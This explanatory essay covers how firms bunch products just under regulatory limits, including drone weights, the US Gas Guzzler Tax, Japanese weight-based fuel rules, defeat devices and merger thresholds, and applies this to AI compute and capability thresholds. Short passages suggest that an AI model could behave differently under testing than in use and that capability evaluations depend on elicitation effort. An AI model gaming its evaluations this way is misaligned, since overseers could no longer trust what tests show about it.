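# How regulated firms design products to sit just under fixed limits, and whether AI capability thresholds invite the same

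## Why regulators use fixed limits, and three ways to end up under one

A regulatory threshold is a fixed value at which a firm's legal duties, costs or permissions change. In the United States, a hobbyist must register a drone that weighs 250 grams or more, and the maker of a passenger car with a fuel-economy rating below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) owes a federal tax on each one sold. Firms know these values in advance and can design products around them. Most of the evidence on how firms respond comes from vehicles, taxes and financial reporting. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because governments and developers have begun to attach duties to fixed amounts of computing power and specified levels of dangerous capability.

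Thresholds of this sort are usually bright-line rules, which decide a case by a number or simple test fixed in advance and leave little to judgement. The alternative is a standard, a principle that officials, auditors or judges apply by judgement, such as a requirement that accounts "reflect the economic substance" of a deal. Lease accounting has used both rules and standards. Standards are slow and expensive to apply. US tax law, for instance, uses a twenty-factor test to separate employees from independent contractors, and the economist Joel Slemrod points out in *Buenas notches* (2013) that many of the factors are difficult or impossible to measure. An employer may not know a worker's status until a dispute is over. With a weight limit, a drone's owner can check its status in seconds on a kitchen scale, and the regulator will get much the same answer.

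Cost matters more because firms keep inventing products. A tax authority cannot write a separate rate for every good on sale, so it sorts goods by features that an inspector can observe. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) explains that this lets the law deal with goods that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Sorting by features requires drawing lines, and standards can eventually produce lines too. According to Slemrod, regulations and rulings gradually make clear which combinations of features fall on which side, and this leads to bunching, which is an excess of products or firms just on the favourable side of a line, usually with a gap on the other.

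The argument from cost does not cover every case. The government already measures fuel economy to a tenth of a mile per gallon, so a tax could vary smoothly with it. Slemrod's other explanation, that people notice and understand a step more readily than a slope, probably matters more here.

### The harm, the proxy and the reading

Every such limit involves a harm the regulator wants to reduce, a proxy the rule uses in place of that harm, and a way of measuring the proxy. For small drones, the harm is a falling drone killing someone, the proxy is weight, and the measurement is a reading on a scale.

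In late 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave a committee of 25 members, the FAA Registration Task Force, less than thirty days to say which drones owners should have to register. The committee's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015) used weight as a proxy for harm. Stockwell and Schulman (2016), two employees of the drone maker DJI, which had sat on the committee, later reviewed the reasoning in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*. They report that the members began with an old estimate that an object hitting a person's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing them. The members then estimated how fast a falling drone would be moving and worked back to a weight. A 250-gram object carries 80 joules at about 25 metres per second. The members liked weight because it was "easy to understand and apply".

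Their wider estimate of risk multiplied five quantities:

deaths per flight hour = chance of a crash × people per square metre × lethal area of the drone × chance that a hit kills × share of people without shelter

Weight mainly affects the fourth factor. The second, population density, varies ten-thousandfold between New York City and Wyoming, by Stockwell and Schulman's figures. They concluded that pilot skill and the number of people below matter far more than the aircraft, and that a limit near 2 kilograms would be realistic. DJI stood to gain from a higher limit, but that doesn't affect the point about population density. The committee had warned the FAA against using 250 grams for anything except registration. Regulators in other countries adopted the figure anyway, and some used it to decide where and how a drone may fly.

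Measurement can also leave a gap between a product's rated and actual values. In September 2025 the news site DroneDJ (2025) reported that DJI gave a tolerance of plus or minus 4 grams for its Mini 5 Pro, so owners would have to check whether their own drone was above or below 250 grams. With fuel economy the gap is wider. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on a test cycle, in which the maker runs a car through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory on a dynamometer, in effect a treadmill for cars. Drivers consistently got worse mileage than the window label showed, so from 1986 the agency multiplied the city result by 0.9 and the highway result by 0.78 before printing them.

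### A notch and a sliding charge

Economists call a threshold a notch when the cost or benefit jumps there, so that a tiny change in the product has a large payoff. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examines in detail the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which has a series of notches. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 mpg and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. A hypothetical sliding charge that fell by $90 for each tenth of a mile per gallon would also drop by $900 between 13.5 and 14.5 mpg, but going from 14.4 to 14.5 would save only $90 instead of the full $900.

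| Improvement in rating | Saving under the actual tax | Saving under a sliding charge |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 to 14.0 mpg | $0 | $90 |
| 14.4 to 14.5 mpg | $900 | $90 |
| 14.5 to 14.6 mpg | $0 | $90 |

Suppose a small spoiler adds 0.1 mpg and costs $50 a car. Under the sliding charge, all three makers fit it. Under the notch, only the maker at 14.4 mpg does, and that maker would fit it even if it cost $800 a car.

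### Three routes under a line

A firm can get under a fixed limit by changing the product, the measurement, or the category the product falls into.

Small drones are a clear example of changing the product to get under a limit. DJI launched the Mavic Mini in October 2019 at 249 grams, light enough that hobbyists in the United States and Canada did not have to register it. DJI presented the weight as a matter of safety, later writing that regulators had called drones under 250 grams the safest and "we took that as a challenge". The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini* (2019) noted that DJI made a 199-gram version for Japan, where the limit was lower. DJI would have had no reason to build a second model if safety alone had fixed the weight at 249 grams. The Japanese version is therefore good evidence that DJI designed to the legal limit, though not that the lighter drone was worse for the public.

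A regulator may want exactly this response. A weight limit that leads manufacturers to build lighter drones appears to have done its job, and Sallee and Slemrod likewise treat some re-engineering of cars as an expected and desirable effect of a fuel-economy tax. The test for every case that follows is whether the harm fell along with the measured number. The answer is often a matter of degree. A car that really improves from 14.4 to 14.5 mpg burns about 57 gallons less over 120,000 miles, so the harm does fall, but the government gives up $900 in tax, or nearly $16 for each gallon saved.

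Lighter drones are probably safer in each collision, because they hit with less energy, but whether they are safer overall is unclear. DC Rainmaker (2020), a site that reviews sports gadgets, noted that getting down to 249 grams involved trade-offs, most notably the loss of obstacle-avoidance sensors. In the committee's formula, the lower weight reduces the chance that a hit kills, while the missing sensors may raise the chance of a crash. DJI's safety argument concerns only the force of the impact. Settling the question would require injury counts per hour flown for light and heavy drones. Britain has meanwhile lowered the weight above which drone users must pass a free online theory test from 250 grams to 100 grams, effective 1 January 2026, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*. The authority expected the change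 to affect up to 500,000 people.

A firm changes the reading when it improves the measured figure by more than it improves the product in use. The crudest way is to repeat a test until it gives a good result, which US fuel-economy rules limit by making manufacturers report and average all valid tests. A subtler way is to build a product that behaves differently in the test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised an emissions test. Some features fall between ordinary engineering and that kind of deception, such as the "skip shift", which at certain speeds forces the driver of a manual car to shift from first gear straight to fourth. Sallee and Slemrod report a popular consensus that carmakers install it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, and that owners can buy kits marketed as disabling it. In a car with such a kit, the tax is based on a gear change that the driver never makes. This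 example is only suggestive, because the motive is hearsay and there is no count of how many owners fit the kits. Drivers who leave the feature alone presumably do save some fuel.

The Chrysler PT Cruiser qualified for an easier fuel-economy standard by changing category. Around 2000, US law required each manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 mpg and its light trucks, which included minivans and sport-utility vehicles (SUVs), to average only 20.7. The PT Cruiser was a small vehicle built on the platform of the Dodge Neon, an economy car, and it won an award as North American Car of the Year, but for fuel economy it counted as a truck. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), a vehicle qualified if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools to create a flat, floor-level surface extending to the rear of the interior. CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating* reported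 that a flattened rear floor and removable back seats were enough for regulators to accept it. The EPA continued to treat the PT Cruiser as a car under the pollution rules.

At 27 mpg, the PT Cruiser would have pulled a car fleet slightly below its target, but it counted as a truck. DaimlerChrysler told the Los Angeles Times that this one model had raised its truck fleet's average by 2% (*Rivals Say Ford's SUV Fuel Plan Is Hot Air*, 2000). The article gives government estimates for that fleet of 20.7 mpg in 1999, exactly the legal minimum, and 21.2 in 2000, so the PT Cruiser accounts for most of the gain. A Sierra Club campaigner complained to CBS News that each sale let the company sell one more giant gas guzzler. That slightly overstates the effect, because the law averages fuel used per mile, which gives extra weight to vehicles that burn more. On that basis, about five PT Cruisers offset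 three SUVs at 15 mpg. The case still fails the test, because although the truck average rose, no vehicle burned less fuel because of the label, and the company gained room to sell vehicles that burned more.

Regulators closed this gap in 2006. The new definition limited the flat-floor clause to vehicles with at least three rows of seats. The changeover ran to the 2011 model year. A government spokesman confirmed to Mayne (2006, *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*) that the PT Cruiser in its existing form would no longer count as a truck.

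### Compliance, avoidance and evasion

Whether the harm fell is separate from whether the firm broke the law. A firm complies with a rule when it does what the rule requires. It avoids a rule when it lawfully arranges its affairs so that the duty does not apply. It evades a rule when it unlawfully escapes a duty that does apply, typically by concealment. Much avoidance is structuring, which means arranging a transaction or product to fall on the favourable side of a line while barely changing its substance.

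Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct that falls between avoidance and evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to the European Union's AI Act and defines it as conduct that stays within the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. In one of the paper's examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. According to the paper, firms have a reason to avoid the AI Act's duties because compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and a reason to keep to its wording because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

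The second criterion is the hard one, because people disagree about what a law intends. Congress exempted light trucks from the Gas Guzzler Tax to spare farm and commercial vehicles. If the truck category in the fuel-economy rules had a similar purpose, the PT Cruiser is a clear case of avoision. Chrysler could reply that the government wrote the flat-floor clause and approved the vehicle under it. The 249-gram drone meets the letter of its rule and is profitable for its maker, but the FAA's committee meant to exempt light drones, so it seems fairer to call it compliance. Using software to hide a car's true emissions from the regulator is evasion, although courts have had to work out where legitimate tuning for a test ends.

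### Three kinds of limit on AI

Fixed limits now apply to AI chips, training compute and model capabilities. Export controls restrict the sale of chips above set performance levels to certain countries. The proxy here is chip performance, a property of a physical product, like the weight of a drone. A training-compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Compute is a proxy for what the finished model might do, and Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that describes it as a proxy that developers can game. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. This proxy is much closer to the harm but harder to measure. No instrument measures a model's abilities as a scale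 measures weight, so the result depends on which tests evaluators choose and how hard they try to bring out the model's full abilities.

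## What economic theory predicts about firms near a limit

Whether a firm improves its product, works on the test or just pays depends largely on the cost of each. A small model of a car near a tax line, using illustrative numbers, shows how those costs interact. Its logic comes from Sallee and Slemrod, who describe a carmaker comparing the cheapest available modification with the tax it would save.

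### A car just short of the line

Suppose a car's fuel-economy rating falls short of the line by d miles per gallon. If the maker leaves it there, every car sold owes a fixed charge T. Closing the gap costs k·d²/2 per car, where k determines how fast the cost climbs. The cost rises with the square of the gap because the first improvements are cheap (a low-friction lubricant, different tyres) and later ones are not. The maker closes the gap when

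k·d²/2 ≤ T, which means d ≤ √(2T/k)

With a tax of T = $1,000 and k = 500, closing a gap of 1 mpg costs $250, a gap of 2 mpg costs $1,000, and a gap of 3 mpg costs $2,250. Firms therefore improve every car within 2 mpg of the line just enough to reach it, and pay the tax on cars further below. They don't take any car past the line, because extra improvement costs money and saves no tax. A chart of ratings would show a cluster of cars at the line and none in the 2 mpg just below it.

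Real charts should be messier, and Sallee and Slemrod's account of car design explains why. Makers choose the engine and body many months before production, when they know the rating only roughly. They learn the exact figure from prototypes, perhaps a few months before production starts, when they can make only small tweaks. Each tweak, such as adding a panel under the car, raises the rating by a set amount, so some cars land slightly past the line. Bunching should also be heavier among popular models, because some costs are the same however many cars the firm sells. A $1 million engine recalibration adds $2,000 per car on a run of 500 and $20 on a run of 50,000. T can include more than tax. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that makers may also pay to avoid the stigma of an official "gas guzzler" label.

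A sliding charge of $500 per mpg would lead every maker to improve its car by 1 mpg, beyond which further improvement costs more than it saves. Under the notch, cars spread evenly over the 2 mpg below the line also improve by 1 mpg on average, but the average cost is $333 instead of $250 because some cars improve by nearly 2 mpg and others by almost nothing. Few economists have defended notches. Sallee and Slemrod cite one exception, a 1985 paper in which Blinder and Rosen found that a single notch can be better value than a flat subsidy because it wastes less money on people who would have bought the product anyway. Sallee and Slemrod suspect that most real notches were not chosen for this reason and are just rough versions of a smooth schedule.

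Even honest bunching can be wasteful. Suppose each extra mile per gallon prevents $300 of harm. Closing a 1 mpg gap for $250 is worthwhile, but closing a 2 mpg gap is not, because it costs $1,000 and prevents only $600 of harm. Under the notch, the maker closes the gap in both cases. Sallee and Slemrod, on somewhat different assumptions, find that such tweaks do net damage once the effective tax per mpg is more than twice the harm each mpg prevents.

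### A cheaper way to pass

Now give the maker a fix that raises the rating only in the test. It costs g = $50 per car. The regulator catches it with probability p = 5% and imposes a fine of F = $10,000 per car. The expected cost is

g + pF = $50 + 5% × $10,000 = $550

The maker cheats when the expected cost of cheating, $550, is less than both the cost of an honest fix and the charge. An honest fix costs more than $550 when a car falls more than about 1.5 mpg short of the line. Makers of cars closer to the line than that improve them honestly, and makers of all the others cheat, including those that would otherwise have paid the charge. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, the expected cost of cheating rises to $1,050, which is more than the charge, so nobody cheats. Cheating and paying the charge cost the same when the chance of detection is 9.5%.

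The table applies these costs to a group of cars spread evenly between 0 and 4 mpg short of the line.

| | 5% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars improved honestly | 37% | 50% |
| Cars improved only in the test | 63% | 0% |
| Cars that pay the charge | 0% | 50% |
| Average rise in rating | 2.0 mpg | 0.5 mpg |
| Average rise on the road | 0.28 mpg | 0.5 mpg |

The weakly enforced rule looks four times as successful in the ratings but achieves little more than half as much on the road. A regulator with only test results would probably conclude that the rule was working well.

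In this model, the expected fine is pF, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so doubling either has the same effect. If the charge is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, a $10,000 fine is too small to stop the cheating, and it would have to rise to $19,000. Making offenders pay the unpaid charge as well only raises the expected cost from $550 to $600. In practice, fines reach their limit before detection does, because a firm can't lose more than it owns.

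If makers had no test-only fix, doubling the charge to $2,000 would lead them to honestly close gaps of up to about 2.8 mpg, rather than 2 mpg. If they can cheat with such a fix for $550, doubling the charge produces no further honest improvement, because makers with gaps above 1.5 mpg already prefer to cheat. It also raises the detection rate needed to deter them from 9.5% to 19.5%. Cutting the charge to $500 would end the cheating, and makers would still honestly close gaps of up to 1.4 mpg. A harsher penalty for missing the line is therefore a poor substitute for checking how firms reach it. The same reasoning applies to any product that can behave differently under test, possibly including an AI model.

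### When the cost of complying is uncertain

The carmaker in this model knows all its costs in advance. In practice, emission standards often take effect several years after regulators announce them, and firms must begin research without knowing whether it will succeed. In *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025) model two competing carmakers that invest in research, learn whether it has worked, and then decide whether to cheat by switching on a defeat device, a design element that makes emission controls work less well on the road than in the test. The regulator inspects the cars before they go on sale. A firm can always comply honestly, but doing so costs more if its research fails.

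A firm that the regulator catches pays the fine and must then comply anyway. The device therefore saves the compliance cost, C, only if it escapes detection. Leaving aside competition between the two firms, and keeping the symbols used above, a firm switches the device on when

pF < (1 − p)·C

Suppose the fine is $100 million, and complying costs $10 million if the research succeeds and $60 million if it fails. At a 5% chance of detection, cheating pays whenever compliance costs more than about $5 million, so the firm cheats even after successful research. At 20% the cut-off is $25 million, and the firm cheats only if its research has failed. At 40% the cut-off is about $67 million, and the firm complies either way.

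Volkswagen may be an example of a firm that cheated even after developing a working technology. Guo and colleagues cite a 2017 book by Ewing, which says the company left its defeat device in place after developing the technology, called BlueMotion. One company's history can't confirm the model, but it counts against the idea that firms cheat only when they have no other way to comply.

The option to cheat also weakens the incentive to invest in research. A firm that intends to cheat regardless benefits from cheaper compliance only if the regulator catches it. If research affects only fixed costs and the chance of detection is 5%, success is worth one-twentieth as much to that firm as to an honest one. Stronger enforcement therefore usually raises investment, but Guo and colleagues found an exception. If failed research also raises the cost of building each car, there is a range of fines in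 which two firms whose research has failed each prefer to cheat when the other is honest and to be honest when the other cheats. Tougher enforcement in that range makes each firm less likely to cheat and undercut the other on price. Failure then does less damage to profits, so both firms spend less on avoiding it.

The condition also implies that a tighter standard needs tighter enforcement, because tightening the standard raises C. Hu, Chopra and Chen (2017) provide some evidence for this in *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers’ Non-compliance*. They used 15 years of on-road measurements from 148,837 vehicles in the European Union and concluded that tighter standards can increase non-compliance.

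### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The table of cars is an example. Before the tax, a higher rating was a fairly reliable sign that a car burned less fuel, because no maker gained by raising the rating without cutting fuel use. With the tax and a 5% chance of detection, cars with the same rating can differ by up to 4 mpg on the road.

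This is a useful warning, but it gives a regulator no guidance on how strongly to reward a flawed measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked that out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for a person who divides effort among several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Teachers can shift their effort this way without cheating, although some do cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing the answers to a state test to students in her geography classes.

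If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − s·B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is how much effort is taken from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour of test preparation, the measured task, is worth $10 (B₁) and an extra hour of other teaching is worth $8 (B₂). If each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from other teaching, the best reward is $6. If it takes a full hour, the best reward falls to $2. If it takes a full hour and the other teaching is worth $12 an hour, the best reward is −$2, so the employer should discourage test preparation even though it has some value. If the two tasks help each other, s is negative and the reward should exceed $10. Random error in the measurement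 moves the best reward closer to zero, because a cautious worker wants compensation for the risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home-remodelling contractor whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how carefully it is done. If a careless job is worth nothing, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This result holds only because the contractor in their model will do some careful work without a bonus. That seems a fair assumption for many builders and teachers, but it is much weaker for polluters, who are usually regulated because they bear little of the harm they cause. A regulator that dropped measurable targets might get very little voluntary effort in return.

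Their more useful finding for regulators is that when performance is hard to measure, restricting the activities that compete with it can serve the same purpose as rewarding it. A ban on defeat devices can be understood this way, because it removes a cheap alternative to real emission control without requiring the regulator to measure every car on every road.

Diesel cars show why a restriction may be necessary. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that most technologies for controlling nitrogen oxides raise fuel consumption in diesel and hybrid diesel engines by about 18 to 21%. Drivers notice fuel bills and sluggish acceleration, but they can't see nitrogen oxides, so a manufacturer can please customers by controlling emissions during the laboratory test and not on the road. The 249-gram drone that lost its obstacle-avoidance sensors is a milder example. Nobody cheated, but the rule rewarded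 low weight and gave no credit for avoiding collisions.

### Rules, standards and blurred lines

Much of the trouble comes from the jump at the line, so a regulator might try replacing the line with a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, points out that adjudicators decide what a standard requires only after people have acted. This usually saves lawmakers the expense of working out a rule in advance, but it makes each case more expensive. The better choice therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. If a rule costs $10 million to write and $100 per case to apply, while a standard costs $1 million and $10,000, the rule is cheaper overall once there are more than about 900 cases. Kaplow adds that when people can cheaply find out what the law requires, they are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content is decided later.

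Kaplow also treats the choice between a rule and a standard as separate from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can, for example, contain a long schedule of thresholds. This matters for gaming because a detailed schedule can divide one large jump into many small ones. In the car model, ten steps of $100 would leave a maker no reason to run a $550 risk for a single step, although a maker far enough from the line might still cheat to clear several steps at once.

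A standard weakens the incentive to bunch because it has no sharp cutoff. Suppose officials judge each car individually, and its chance of owing the $1,000 charge falls steadily from 100% to zero over a range of 4 mpg. Each extra mile per gallon then saves an expected $250, so no particular rating is worth aiming for, and a maker in the middle of the range improves its car by half a mile per gallon. Firms can still game a standard in other ways. A firm that alone knows its compliance costs can exaggerate them to whoever applies the standard. If the officials rely on the same laboratory test, a change that improves only the test result will mislead them just as well.

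### What the models leave open

Theory predicts the direction of these responses much more firmly than their size. Outsiders rarely know what a tweak costs a carmaker, and the cheating condition depends on the firm's own belief about its chance of being caught, which may be badly wrong. Counting products near a limit can help show how many firms responded, but not whether their products improved, because in the model an honest car and a cheating car end up with the same rating. Telling them apart requires a separate measurement of the harm, such as emissions on the road.

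How firms comply with a limit can determine whether the policy benefits society. Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, estimated what stronger enforcement of the European Union's car emission standards would have done. Firms would have had to adopt more expensive technology, and both their profits and the benefit to car buyers would have fallen further. But the reductions in carbon dioxide and other harms would have been enough larger for the standards to leave society better off overall.

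## Counting products near the line

Until 2001 Britain taxed cars in steps according to engine size. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that this may explain why so many cars there had engines of 1,399 cubic centimetres. This is reasonable, but the large number alone proves little until we know how many of these engines carmakers would have built without the tax. A bunching study tries to estimate that.

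Researchers first sort products into narrow bands, such as 10 kilograms of weight, and count the products in each. They then estimate the counterfactual, which is the count each band would have had without the threshold. To do this, they usually leave out the bands next to the threshold, fit a smooth curve through the rest, and use the curve to estimate the counts in the omitted bands. If the curve predicts 100 models in a band and manufacturers sold 150, the excess is 50. Those 50 models would have been in other bands without the rule, so careful researchers also add them back to the bands they probably came from and fit the curve again.

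Researchers can't observe how products would be distributed without the threshold, and a smooth curve is only a guess at it. The better studies therefore also check whether the excess disappears where there is no reward for it, and whether it moves when the threshold moves.

### Ratings ending in .5

Sallee and Slemrod obtained an Internal Revenue Service list of every car model taxed under the Gas Guzzler Tax between 1980 and 2009, with ratings to a tenth of a mile per gallon. From 1991, the amount of tax changed only at ratings ending in .5.

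Without the tax, roughly as many models should end in .4 as in .5. From 1991 to 2009, 99 taxed models ended in .4 and 150 in .5. Chance alone would produce at least that many at .5 about 7 times in 10,000. Fitting a curve to the whole distribution raises the expected number at .5 only from 124.5 to about 125, because the two decimals are so close together.

The excess is therefore clear but small, at about 25 models out of 1,221, or about 48 if ratings ending in .3 and .6 are included. The main exceptions were very expensive cars with very low fuel economy, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars. Popular models bunched more, as expected if some of the costs of a tweak are fixed. Among cars close to a line, a model with twice the sales of another was about 3 percentage points more likely to be on the favourable side.

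Sallee and Slemrod tested whether engineering alone could favour ratings that end in .5 by checking vehicles with no tax at stake. They used EPA test results to calculate the same rating for 5,422 cars efficient enough to escape the tax and 3,236 light trucks that were exempt from it, and found no bunching in either group. They also found a roughly even spread in 18,045 ratings under the federal fleet-average rules, which rely on the same laboratory tests but offer no reward at .5. It is hard to think of an engineering explanation that would apply only to cars subject to the tax.

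The response was much larger at 22.5 mpg, where the tax begins and a car can avoid the "gas guzzler" label. A curve fitted to models further from this line predicted that 57% of those within 1 mpg of it would be above it, but 82% were. If all the extra models came from just below the line, carmakers lifted 25 out of every 43 models that would otherwise have paid the tax. This estimate depends far more on the curve, which has to bridge a gap of 2 mpg. If the curve had predicted 70%, the same data would imply that carmakers lifted only 12 out of every 30.

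The tax's early years give some support to the larger figure. The line rose from 15 mpg in 1980 to 19 mpg in 1983, and each year most models that would have fallen just below the new line were gone. But the fleet-average rules took effect at about the same time and raised ratings generally, so the tax doesn't explain the whole change.

Canada provides a cleaner test. In March 2007 its government introduced taxes and rebates that changed in steps. This apparently surprised carmakers, who had already designed their 2007 models. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 of these models to their 2008 versions. Only 46 changed tax or rebate band, 41 of them for the better. Among models that started within 0.3 litres per 100 km of a better band and whose rating changed, 26 finished within 0.2 litres of the line on the better side, and 3 finished within 0.2 litres on the worse side. This comparison doesn't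 need a fitted curve, because each model's 2007 rating shows where it started.

### Window labels and the cost of small tweaks

Carmakers also bunch cars at cutoffs that carry no tax. The fuel-economy label on a new American car shows whole numbers, so raising a highway result from 29.49 to 29.50 mpg raises the rating buyers see from 29 to 30. Sallee and Slemrod examined label ratings from 1978 to 1983 and from 1998 to 2007, and found an excess of results that round up.

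| Rating | Models ending in .4 or .5 | Expected at .5 | Actual at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Guzzler Tax | 249 | 124.5 | 150 |
| Highway label | 1,424 | 712 | 791 |
| City label | 1,382 | 691 | 742 |
| Highway label, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors only | 492 | 246 | 290 |

The three Detroit companies bunched more than the rest. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that these companies had more reason to fine-tune cars for American rules because they sold a larger share of their output in the United States. They also suggest that the companies had more practice at it because the fleet-average rules often constrained them.

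To estimate whether the tweaks made for the Gas Guzzler Tax were worth their cost, Sallee and Slemrod used this formula:

net benefit per car = (e − τ/2) × Δ

Here e is the value of the harm prevented by each extra mile per gallon (mpg), τ is the average tax saving per mpg on the tweaks carmakers made, and Δ is the average rise in rating across all taxed cars. The formula halves τ because the tweaks range in cost from almost nothing to nearly as much as the tax they save, so on average they cost about half the saving.

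They set e at $800, the average drop in tax for each extra mile per gallon (mpg). But a car that gains 0.1 mpg and saves $800 in tax saves $8,000 per mpg, and one that gains 0.2 mpg for the same saving saves $4,000 per mpg. They estimate τ at $4,766 from the pattern of bunching, and the average rise in rating was only about 0.0066 mpg.

(800 − 4,766/2) × 0.0066 ≈ −$10.50

On these figures, the tweaks cost society about $10.50 more per taxed car than they were worth. Sallee and Slemrod estimate that the same kind of late adjustment would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car under a smooth charge. In the published version of their paper (2012), they likewise conclude that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies.

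The result depends heavily on the $800 figure. If each extra mile per gallon prevented more than about $2,400 of harm, the same tweaks would produce a net benefit. The calculation also assumes that a higher rating means less fuel burned on the road. If some of the tweaks worked only in the laboratory, the loss was larger.

### Heavier cars in Japan

In Japan, carmakers responded to a fuel-economy rule by making some cars heavier. The rule based each car's target on its weight, and the target fell in steps as weight rose. Until 2008, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. Each company's fleet had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so a company could lower that average by adding weight to a car just short of a step.

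Ito and Sallee (2018) measured the response in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the published paper, manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. They had changed the product itself, as the Chrysler PT Cruiser's designers did when they flattened its floor, but they did so to reach an easier category. The added weight made the cars burn more fuel and put everyone outside them in more danger.

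In a 2014 working paper, Ito and Sallee sorted every model on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year, into 10-kilogram bands by weight. Under the old rules, there were 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. In 2009 the government introduced new rules with narrower steps, and the peaks moved to the new steps, which is about as strong as evidence of cause can be without an experiment.

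The amount of weight added is less certain, because it depends on what each car would otherwise have weighed. Ito and Sallee assumed that every extra car at a step would have been somewhere on the step below. An extra car at 1,520 kilograms, for example, would have weighed between 1,270 and 1,520. Carmakers may have moved some cars up two steps, so Ito and Sallee describe their result as a lower bound.

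The average could still be too high if most of the cars had started just below the line. Ito and Sallee reply that the data show no obvious gaps there. At 1,520 kilograms the excess was 285 models, counting each year's models separately, while the curve predicted only about 100 per band. If all 285 had come from the nearest 30 kilograms, those three bands would have been almost empty. The reply is convincing on this point, but the average still depends a good deal on the width of the steps. Estimates for ordinary cars ranged from 52 to 147 kilograms under the old rules, when most steps were 250 kilograms wide, and from 50 to 92 kilograms under the new rules, when most were less than half as wide.

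The working paper estimated the cost of the extra weight by counting only the danger to other people. It used an estimate that 1,000 extra pounds raise a car's chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, or about 0.02 points for 110 kilograms. At $9.3 million per life, that comes to $2,026 for each affected car. For 10% of the 5 million cars sold each year, the total is about $1.0 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. An earlier draft, which Ito and Sallee circulated in January 2014, put the added weight at about 100 kilograms and the loss at $1,525 per affected car, or $686 million a year. Both versions used 10%, so the share of models affected is much firmer than the dollar figure.

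The working paper also applied the 10% to sales, although it is a share of models. If the heavier models had sold badly, the true cost would be lower. But Nakamura and Nakayama, two economists who studied monthly Japanese data from 2005 to 2021, found that models adjusted to pass a weight step gained 31% in relative market share. The working paper may therefore have understated the number of heavier cars on the road.

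A single target for all cars would not necessarily have been better, because it is expensive for makers of large cars. Ito and Sallee found that the weight-based rule cost less than a flat target without credit trading, but twice as much as a flat target that let companies buy and sell credits. In a 2015 revision, they attributed 30% of the rule's total cost to the distortion of weight.

### Mergers sized to avoid review

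Companies can bunch deals, as well as products, just below a limit. In the United States, companies that plan to merge must notify the antitrust agencies if the deal is worth more than a set amount ($101 million in 2022). In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more mergers than expected just below the limit.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), an earlier summary by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes their checks on deals made between 2001 and 2019. As with the car tax, the excess appears only where companies have something to gain. It moved with the limit, which changes each year. The researchers found no excess around the following year's limit or among hotel and real-estate deals, which never require notification.

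The contracts show how companies got under the limit. Deals just below it were more likely to include earnouts, payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later. Earnouts give the buyer some discretion over the value it assigns to the deal. Buyers also paid lower premiums for private companies and offered the sellers other benefits, such as extended insurance for directors and a job for the chief executive. Much of this looks like structuring, since the buyer gets the same company and only the stated price is lower.

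Kepler and colleagues also looked for harm, which few bunching studies do. When a deal just below the limit joined two direct competitors, the share prices of other companies in the industry rose, as they would if investors expected weaker competition. In retail, the prices of rivals' products rose after such deals. But these results don't show that trimming the deal price to fit under the limit caused the harm. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported mergers with publicly traded targets, where companies are unlikely to have trimmed the price. These mergers also led to less research spending and more concentrated industries. Small, unreviewed mergers apparently do harm whether or not the companies trimmed the price.

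### Responses that leave no cluster

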